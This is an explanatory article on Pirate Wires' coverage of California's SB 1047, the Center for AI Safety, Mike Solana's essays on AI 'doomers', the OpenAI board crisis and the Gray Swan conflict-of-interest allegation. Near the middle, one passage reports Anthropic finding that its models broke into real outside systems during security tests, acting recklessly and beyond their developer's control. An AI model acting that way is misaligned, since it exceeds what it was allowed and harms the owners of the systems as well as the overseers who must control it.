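# Pirate Wires' Coverage of AI Safety Groups and SB 1047

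## Pirate Wires, the Center for AI Safety and California's SB 1047

Pirate Wires is an American media company that publishes news and opinion about technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, who also works in marketing at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, started it as an email newsletter in the summer of 2020. In 2023 he wrote essays against people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The site called them "doomers", a mostly pejorative term for people who think AI may well wipe out humanity or do comparable damage, and "decels", short for "decelerationists", people who want to slow AI development.

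In 2024 the site covered SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Brandon Gorrell, Sanjana Friedman and a guest author, Dean W. Ball, wrote the main pieces. They gave much of their attention to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that was one of the groups behind the bill, and to its director, Dan Hendrycks. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

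### Who runs Pirate Wires

The newsletter first ran on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters. Solana then hired writers and editors, and Pirate Wires moved to its own paywalled website. In *About Us*, Solana gives his title as editor-in-chief and lists several newsletters under the company's name. One of them, the Industry, covers the technology business and published the site's main explainer on SB 1047.

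The sources of funding for this growth are only partly on record. Solana (2024) wrote in *We Are the Media Now* in early July that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, around the start of 2023, but he named no investors. Secondary accounts list Founders Fund and its co-founder Peter Thiel as backers, and Solana has maintained that the company is independent.

His job at Founders Fund is better documented. Suderman (2022), in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, described him as a vice president who ran the firm's branding, and named Airbnb and Stripe among its investments. Founders Fund now lists him as Chief Marketing Officer. It isn't clear when his title changed, so his rank in 2023 and 2024 is uncertain, though the work looks much the same. The firm raised $6 billion for a single fund in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises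 $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026).

Solana therefore edits a site that covers technology regulation while working for an investor in technology companies. He does not claim to be neutral. In the July 2024 essay he asked people in the industry to bring their scoops to him instead of to "journalists who hate you", and argued that readers trust writers more when the writers share their biases. He also rejected the label "techno optimistic" and said that he criticises technology companies all the time. Critics see a narrower range of targets. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), which excerpts a hostile Business Insider article on "pro-tech media", lists targets ranging from Anthony Fauci to diversity activists at Google and the chief executive of NPR. A group asking the state to regulate AI fits easily on that list. This background shows which way an article is likely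 to lean, but not whether a particular claim is true. Readers can check many of the claims about SB 1047 against public documents.

### The Center for AI Safety and its funders

CAIS does technical research on the risks of AI systems, gives outside researchers access to computing power, and campaigns to draw public attention to those risks. Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher trained at Berkeley, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. It is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The heads of companies that SB 1047 would regulate had therefore endorsed, at least on paper, the view that Pirate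 Wires called doomerism.

CAIS also set up a separate lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, and it was the Action Fund that backed the bill. The two are easy to confuse, and Friedman put the abbreviation "CAIS" after the Action Fund's name.

The coverage also repeatedly mentions Effective Altruism (EA) and Open Philanthropy. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members conclude that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else, because extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations. EA donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the movement's largest grantmaker. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money. In July 2024 Friedman wrote that the Action Fund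 got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, though she gave no figures.

### What it means to sponsor a bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its "author", whereas in the US Congress that person is the "sponsor". A sponsor in California is an outside group that proposes a bill or helps to draft it, and then campaigns for it. Trade associations, unions and charities routinely do this. The author of SB 1047 was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

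SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, a youth organisation called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, whose parent group campaigns against corporate power and for a guaranteed income. Their role was already public when Friedman listed them in July. Committee staff in Sacramento write a public analysis of each bill before a hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, lists all three sponsors on its opening page. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), from 18 June, also lists them.

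### The bill as Friedman described it

On 17 July 2024 Pirate Wires published Friedman's *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a guide for developers subtitled "A Cheat Sheet". It sets out the bill's text as it stood after the June amendments. Friedman plainly disliked the bill, but most of the piece explains it, with long quotations from the text and a link to the rest.

The duties applied only to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also counted. Friedman noted that no existing model met the main threshold. The largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about half that much computing. But the computing used to train frontier models was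 growing four- to fivefold a year, so she expected several models to pass the threshold within a year or so.

Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The developer also had to write a safety protocol, including tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no "unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". After that, the bill required yearly reviews, a yearly certificate of compliance and, from 2028, outside audits. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a company broke the rules, the state Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

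The bill addressed "critical harm," which included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting autonomously, and other threats as serious as these.

A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board, would have received the certificates, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on violations. Friedman correctly stressed that these officials would be unelected, although the Senate would have had to confirm the governor's three appointees to the board. She also relayed a complaint from the Context Fund, an AI policy group, that the new bodies would have "unilateral power" to set and enforce safety standards. The complaint is overstated because, under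 the committee's summary, the division could advise on enforcement, but only the Attorney General could bring a case, and a court would decide it.

Set beside the committee's summary, the guide has three further slips, and all of them make the bill look broader than it was.

- Friedman wrote that from 2027 the division could change the thresholds as it saw fit. It could change the computing thresholds, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only a new law could alter the $100 million floor. Her description does fit fine-tuned models, which at that stage had no dollar floor.
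- In quoting the clause on autonomous models, she put the word "deleterious" in square brackets where the bill had a much narrower test: conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it.
- She wrote that a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety incident whether or not the behaviour did any harm. The definition opens with a condition that she left out. The event had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

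The last is the most serious, because a developer relying on the guide would have expected to report every odd thing a model did. But Friedman came closer to describing the shutdown rule correctly than some better-known critics. She wrote that it applied to derivative versions of a model only if the developer controlled them, and she did not repeat the popular claim that the rule would kill open-source AI.

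### Vagueness and perjury

Two of her criticisms were common among the bill's opponents. The first, which she took from Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who once led Google Brain, was that the requirements were so vague that leading AI scientists would disagree about how to meet them. (She described him as Google Brain's current head, but he had left years before.) The second, which followed from the first, was that no one could swear under penalty of perjury that a model's risk was not unreasonable if scientists disagreed about what harm it could do.

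Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), released two days before the veto, is the fullest published check on claims of this kind. It doesn't mention Pirate Wires and covers only errors by the bill's opponents. On vagueness, it rebuts a stronger claim than Friedman's, that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. The bill didn't require this, since it stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

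Friedman's version is better supported. Brookings accepted that it is hard to discover everything a large model can do, and that the industry was still working out how to test for it. It also accepted that "reasonable assurance" was a less established standard than "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries. The Assembly committee was friendly to the bill and called its demands "not onerous", but wrote that some of its terms needed refinement. The bill was therefore vague in places, though whether that was a fault is a matter of legal taste. Leaving the details to developers would have let the rules keep up with the science, whereas a fixed list of tests would have dated quickly. But a company lawyer would have had reason to worry about a yearly certificate that depended on an unfamiliar phrase.

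The perjury point is weaker. The bill did require a sworn statement, as Friedman wrote, but perjury in California requires willfully stating as true something one knows to be false. Someone who signed in good faith would not have committed perjury, even if they turned out to be wrong or their colleagues disagreed. Wiener made this point in a public reply to the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Friedman did not go that far and only asked a rhetorical question. She also wrote that "AI researchers" would sign the statement, whereas the spring version of the bill, as summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, assigned the yearly certification to the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Critics did have a fair point, recorded by Brookings, that an ambitious prosecutor might have used the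 clause aggressively, even though perjury charges are rare.

### The August amendments and what followed

Within a month of the Pirate Wires guide, the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed much of what the guide had criticised. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, listed the changes in *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the amended text. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave part of its work to an enlarged board of nine. They also removed the penalty of perjury, leaving ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", fine-tuned models got a floor of $10 million, and the state could now seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent risk of it. Many of the changes followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, and there is no sign that Pirate Wires caused any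 of them. The $100 million threshold, the shutdown capability and the duty to report incidents stayed.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them. He then convened a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report informed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish redacted safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, but the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor.

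The main dates are these:

- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **May 2024:** The Senate passes it by 32 votes to 1.
- **17 July 2024:** Pirate Wires publishes Friedman's guide.
- **August 2024:** The Appropriations Committee amends the bill, and both houses approve the final text before the end of the month.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes it.
- **June 2025:** The governor's expert group publishes its final report.
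- **September 2025:** The legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it.

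## Mike Solana's 2023 essays on AI "doomers"

Solana set out his view of AI doomers in two essays in 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced. The first, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, was one of his Tuesday digests. He almost certainly sent it on 4 April, since it mentions that Twitter had swapped its icon for the Doge dog that Monday. He was responding to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky is also the best-known of the "rationalists", a community centred on the Bay Area and the internet that tries to improve human reasoning and overlaps with EA. In November Solana wrote *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, about the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

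### What Yudkowsky proposed

TIME published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't signed because it asked for too little. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human life, and that engineers couldn't learn from a failure with a superhuman AI, as they usually do from failures, because everyone would be dead. OpenAI planned to have some future AI solve the problem, and he thought that hearing this should make any sensible person panic.

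He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a cap on computing power that would fall over time. Governments would agree to these limits and track every sale of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Allied nuclear powers should also be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such training.

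Solana quoted both passages accurately, but his own summary was looser. He wrote that Yudkowsky proposed to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which omits the agreement and changes the target from a building to a country. He also wrote that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot, but GPT-4 was already out and Yudkowsky's article was about what might come after it. Other coverage was less accurate, such as VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which said Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they continued the research.

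Yudkowsky had already answered that reading on Twitter on 30 and 31 March. He said he meant a strike with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk he accepted was that the other country might retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also distinguished lawful force, which states use to uphold a law or treaty, from what people ordinarily call violence. He conceded to his critics that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that bombed an outsider would be doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

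Solana called Yudkowsky's clarifications an attempt to "obfuscate". That is unfair, because they are blunt and take nothing back. But Solana's main charge stands, since Yudkowsky did accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the training of powerful AI, and he repeated this when challenged. Solana's mistake was to describe a proposal for states to enforce a treaty as a call for "real-world violence", as if it were comparable to pipe bombs. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. A small chance of nuclear war could be the better bet if Yudkowsky is right that everyone will otherwise die, but the proposal is mad if the danger is as speculative as Solana thought.

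### The "intelligence signal"

Solana spent little of the essay on that probability. Yudkowsky had given an example of how an AI could cause catastrophe, in which it emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets proteins made to order. Solana dismissed this as "magic, basically". He also recounted how the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior colleague, thought that even a tiny chance of this was reason to stop. Work continued, Solana wrote, and "Now we have nuclear power."

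The Teller story supports Solana's argument less well than he thought. Work continued because Hans Bethe and other physicists did the calculation and found that the fire would not spread. Yudkowsky complains that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a superhuman AI. Solana admitted that Teller was only one anecdote but added that the doomers had none. However, nobody could cite a past example of a disaster that leaves no survivors.

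Solana was more interested in why people believe in the danger. He argued that AI stands for intelligence itself, so people who fear it publicly are hinting that they have some special insight into intelligence. In his view, when most of Yudkowsky's fans said "we're all going to die", they roughly meant "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it". He thought this also explained why thoughtful people in technology had not objected to the talk of airstrikes, since they had reputations for thoughtfulness to protect.

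Some people surely pick up their fears this way, and they are likely to be found in a community that prizes cleverness. But Solana offered little evidence beyond the mild reaction of people he followed online. His theory also doesn't easily explain why experts such as Hinton and Bengio signed the CAIS extinction statement the following month, since they had no need to prove that they understood AI. And people who adopted their fears out of vanity could still be right about the risk.

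### Do doomers believe what they say?

Solana also doubted that most doomers believed their own warnings, and compared them with opponents of abortion. He is pro-choice, and wrote that he had never believed most people who call abortion murder. If a factory down the block were killing newborn babies, he asked, why wouldn't they be planting pipe bombs there? He considered the average doomer likewise "incurably moderate", and wrote that Yudkowsky, judging by his "revealed preferences (podcasts generally)", had no plans to take up arms against the engineers down the road. Solana concluded that supposedly rational people were saying things they clearly didn't believe, and that this cast doubt on most of what they recommended.

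Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply to this kind of argument three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wrote that violence would not work, so a sincere believer has no reason to use it. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher died, someone else would find the same result a few months later. He also used abortion as a comparison. A campaigner who gets one state to ban it has prevented some abortions, which the campaigner would consider a solid gain, but shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody, because a superhuman AI built anywhere would kill people everywhere. He argued that only a ban that held in every country would help, and that only governments can impose one.

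This mostly refutes Solana's inference. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and nobody thinks they were faking their fear. Yudkowsky's reply does have a gap, because he conceded that stopping some of the research would gain "slightly more time", and a desperate person might think that worth committing a crime for. The argument that violence would be futile may not apply to that person, though the moral case against murder still does.

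### "You're going to get someone killed"

Solana ended by warning that talk like Yudkowsky's would get someone killed, because many unstable people are looking for a reason to do something terrible. This is hard to reconcile with his charge that doomers are insincere, since he treats them as frauds for staying peaceful but also as dangerous if anyone believes them. Still, the prediction has held up better than the rest of the essay.

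In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about four in the morning, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Officials said he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman. They allege he wrote in it that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Solana had applied a similar test of sincerity to doomers, but the early reports don't connect the suspect with his essay or with the TIME article. The suspect had posted about 34 messages on the forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said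 that none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that doomers should look hard at what they had "helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported his remark alongside the obvious retort that AI executives, including Altman, had themselves warned of mass destruction. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame AI safety groups. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, and said that preventing this needed constant work. Solana, on the other side of the debate, gave roughly the same warning. The risk is a good reason to choose words carefully, but not to keep quiet about a danger that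 may be real, because any sufficiently grave warning could set somebody off.

### What Solana conceded

Despite his insults, Solana accepted a fair amount of the doomers' case. He wrote that AI carried "a great deal of risk" and that he had been saying so for about a year. He agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could predict what a sufficiently advanced AI would want or do. He wrote that the criticism that it is dangerous and stupid to build something nobody can understand "resonates with me", and he wanted much more transparency from AI companies. California's SB 53 later required some of that transparency.

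He also said that real evidence could change his mind, and that he would then be willing to say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds". Some evidence of a lesser danger has since appeared. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests after discounting signs that their environment was real. The models acted recklessly and beyond their developer's control, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, which fall far short of the "actual, impending, literal apocalypse" that Solana asked to see.

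### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity before any investor. Futurism reported that four directors voted him out: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever changed his mind, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

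Solana's essay for Pirate Wires that month presented the firing as the work of a "doomsday cult" whose members wanted status. As evidence, he cited Toner's and McCauley's careers, Dustin Moskovitz's investments and a remark Toner reportedly made during the crisis.

Solana had good grounds for saying that EA had a foothold on OpenAI's board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she went to Georgetown, and McCauley had sat on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. OpenAI's connection to Open Philanthropy also predated the dispute. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 until 2021 and later moved to Anthropic, where his wife is president (Fortune,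 2025). But D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties to EA, and Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without them.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic (2021) named him among the investors in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million that May. Coacci wrote that he and Tuna have since moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Solana called this a conflict of interest, and the charge had some basis. Reuters reported during the crisis that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about running OpenAI and merging the two companies. Amodei declined. Still, Moskovitz was not on the board, so the conflict would matter only if Toner or McCauley had acted for the benefit of a donor linked to their past or present work, and Solana had no evidence that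 either did.

The charge is also in tension with his own explanation. He argued that the directors wanted status rather than money, but then gave an investor's financial stake as a reason to distrust them. Both could be true, because a person's position can create a conflict of interest whatever their motives. If so, the stake still isn't evidence that a cult was at work.

During the talks about bringing Altman back, Toner reportedly said that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Futurism, retelling a New York Times report, gave a stronger version, in which she thought destroying OpenAI would be more consistent with the mission than bringing Altman back. Either version must have sounded fanatical to employees about to lose their jobs. The remark is also a fairly literal reading of OpenAI's charter, which said the organisation would consider its mission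 fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI had deliberately set itself up differently from an ordinary company, whose directors could hardly say such a thing.

### The directors' own reasons

When Solana wrote, the board had explained almost nothing, so he offered a theory about the directors' beliefs. The directors' later accounts are mostly about Altman's honesty. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She and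 McCauley also defended the decision in a joint article in *The Economist* that month.

Toner had reasons to present herself well, and she had a personal quarrel with Altman. According to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, he had reprimanded her over an academic paper he saw as critical of OpenAI, and had tried to get her off the board in the weeks before the firing. Other evidence supports her, though. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found out that it had approved only one.

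That episode does involve safety, so safety had something to do with the firing. But a director wouldn't need to believe in the apocalypse, or even have an opinion about extinction, to want to know whether the chief executive was telling the truth about safety approvals.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion about motive. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust and had ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. The same announcement cleared Altman to stay, so nobody involved had much reason to flatter the former directors. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi called the inquiry "mostly fake" and complained that it never produced a public report. He also quoted new reporting in which some board members said a second investigation might be necessary.

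Solana ended by worrying about Microsoft's new power over OpenAI and about groupthink on his own side, rather than celebrating Altman's return. Microsoft got a non-voting seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024. On groupthink, Toner later said that employees had rallied behind Altman because they had heard of only two possible outcomes, his return on his own terms or the end of the company.

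## The conflict-of-interest allegation against Dan Hendrycks

Two days after Friedman's guide to the bill, Gorrell (2024) reported in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that Hendrycks, who had helped to write the bill, had co-founded a company that might profit if it passed. The company, Gray Swan, sells security products for AI systems and had announced its public launch on 16 July. Pirate Wires dates the article 19 July 2024. A promotional copy gives 19 June, which must be a mistake, because the article mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July.

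According to Gorrell, Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, CAIS created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Fund to co-sponsor SB 1047, which the Fund wrote "in all but name". The bill would make AI companies pay for outside audits, and Gray Swan had products that could help them prepare. He argues that Hendrycks might therefore make money from a market he had helped to create, and gain "outsized power" over AI companies by setting the standards they had to meet.

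The headline states the conflict of interest as a fact, but in the article Gorrell wrote only that the connections revealed what "could be a significant conflict of interest". He phrased the financial charge as a question.

### Who wrote the bill

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, provided most of the evidence for the early part of the chain. In *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he said that CAIS had set up the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting it. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities such as CAIS, but the Fund's tax status allows more of it. Wiener had already put out an "intent bill" in 2023, a placeholder announcing that he wanted to legislate on AI, and he asked the co-sponsors to help him develop it.

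According to an editor's note that Pirate Wires added after the article appeared, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS then set up the Fund, and Wiener then approached the Fund about co-sponsoring the bill. The note is inconsistent, because it also reports Calvin as saying that the Fund was created after Wiener's approach about co-sponsoring. In both versions Wiener made the first contact, which makes it hard to believe that Hendrycks came up with the law to suit his business, though it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest.

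The Fund clearly helped to write SB 1047, but saying it did so "in all but name" gives it too much credit. Calvin said on the podcast that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Gorrell quoted this, then moved on after remarking that it might be "an issue of semantics". Calvin also seems to have said that the sponsors proposed amendments to the wording, though the podcast's automatic transcript is garbled at this point. The quotation in Pirate Wires leaves this out. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, likewise credited Hendrycks with "a big role" in the drafting. But at least one large piece of the bill came from elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author, Scott Alexander, supported the bill, Economic Security California Action contributed the plan for CalCompute, a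 public computing cluster.

Hendrycks's own role is easier to establish. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread defending it and linked to a page, paid for by the Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which approved it that day by nine votes to one, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

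Gray Swan was still in "stealth mode" at the time, not yet announced to the public, which is the most awkward fact in the article for Hendrycks. Unless he told them, legislators who heard him speak as the head of a nonprofit would have had no easy way to learn that he also had a stake in a company selling AI safety tools. Gorrell didn't say whether Hendrycks had told them, and made surprisingly little of the point.

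### The audit clause

The allegation also depends on the bill creating a market for audits. In early June 2024, the bill only required the proposed Frontier Model Division to set up an "optional" scheme for accrediting auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later amended the bill to make audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

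A committee of legislators added the compulsory audits four months after Wiener introduced the bill. Calvin said the same in August, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the committee's analysis, written a month before anyone at Pirate Wires raised the matter, supports his account. The sponsors may still have privately encouraged the change.

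The committee's later conduct suggests that it needed little encouragement. In July 2025 it added compulsory audits to SB 53, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported, although the CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor that bill. The law that Newsom signed did not include the requirement. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the main difference between the Illinois act and the comparable laws in California and New York. Large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

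Gorrell's article originally said, incorrectly, that the clause let the Frontier Model Division designate the auditors. Another editor's note withdrew this claim. The error made the story look worse for Hendrycks, because it implied that an agency his own lobbying group had helped to design could steer business to his company. The mistake was understandable, since the committee's June version did have the division accrediting auditors.

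By the end of August the clause had changed again. The version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), moved the first audits up to 2026 and required them every year. Calvin explained that developers could pick their own auditor and that the state would make rules for conducting a fair audit.

### Gray Swan as auditor

The simplest way for Hendrycks to profit would have been for Gray Swan to carry out the audits. People had suggested this online before Gorrell's article, and Hendrycks answered them on 17 July. He wrote that the bill's audits were of the kind done by the accounting firm PwC, in which auditors would check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not "was your testing good enough". In another reply he said that offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan, and that as an adviser he had no part in any such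 efforts.

Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", not simply as an adviser, and that a company with no plan to offer audits could still decide to offer them later.

The bill's final text mostly supports Hendrycks's comparison with PwC. Much like a financial auditor, an auditor under the bill would have checked whether the developer had met its duties, listed any breaches and assessed its internal controls. But one of those duties was to take "reasonable care" in testing for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could hardly judge that without some view of how good the tests were, so the distinction Hendrycks drew was less clear than he suggested.

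In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047 and wrote, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". This rules out future audits as well as current plans for them, which closes the gap Gorrell had found. A company can break such a promise, but the bill called for an independent audit. Gray Swan already had security products and would have struggled to pass as independent while selling them to the companies it audited, so it had to choose between the two businesses.

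### Gray Swan as a seller of tests

Gorrell's better argument was that Gray Swan could leave the auditing to others and still sell developers what they needed to pass. Its tool Shade automatically attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and its Cygnet language models are built to resist such attacks. Gorrell wrote that a firm like PwC could only audit a developer using data that "a tool like Shade" had already collected.

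Gray Swan's statement only partly addresses this. The company said its products "are not and will not be designed to satisfy any of the auditing requirements". But the bill also had separate testing requirements, which had been in it from the start. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The statement doesn't rule out selling Shade to developers for that testing. Gray Swan also wrote that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill". That may be true of its plans, but the bill could still have brought it customers.

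The money at stake depended on how many companies the bill would cover and whether it would lead them to buy outside safety tools. No known model yet met the bill's main threshold, which included a $100 million minimum, and only a handful of companies were likely to build one that did in the next few years. The big developers had their own staff for this work, and the committee noted that the required assessments broadly matched what these companies already claimed to do. Some of them would have bought outside tools even without the law, and others would not have bought any.

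Gorrell's article gives only one price, for a contract worth about £129,000 that Gray Swan won from the UK government to work on safeguards and on measuring how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. If ten developers had crossed the threshold, a generous number for the early years, and each had spent that amount with Gray Swan, the company would have taken in about £1.3 million. If each had spent ten times as much, the total would have been about £13 million. Sums like these matter a good deal to a new company, and its shares might have risen by more than the sales alone would justify, because investors like to see an industry's richest firms on a customer list. Smaller developers might also have copied the large ones. Even so, this would have been far from a captive market of every AI company in California.

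Gorrell, by contrast, thought the UK contract put Gray Swan close to regulators and in a good position to sponsor a law like SB 1047 in Britain, though he gave no evidence that anyone at the company had considered this. The contract is at least as good evidence that governments were paying for Gray Swan's work without such a law.

Hendrycks could therefore still have made a modest profit from the sale of tests, despite the denial about auditing. According to the same statement, he would divest "his entire financial stake" to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. After that, he would gain nothing from any of Gray Swan's sales.

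### Gray Swan as a setter of standards

Gorrell's last charge was that if Gray Swan's tools came to define best practice, the company and Hendrycks would have created both the standards for judging AI models safe and "the mechanisms by which to enforce those standards".

The part about enforcement is wrong, since only the Attorney General could enforce the bill's safety duties against developers. The part about standards has some merit. Under the final text, developers had to consider "industry best practices", along with guidance from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from a state agency and from other reputable standard-setters. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also compare its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of the leading developers had used Shade, a company that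 used something weaker might have had to justify that choice in court.

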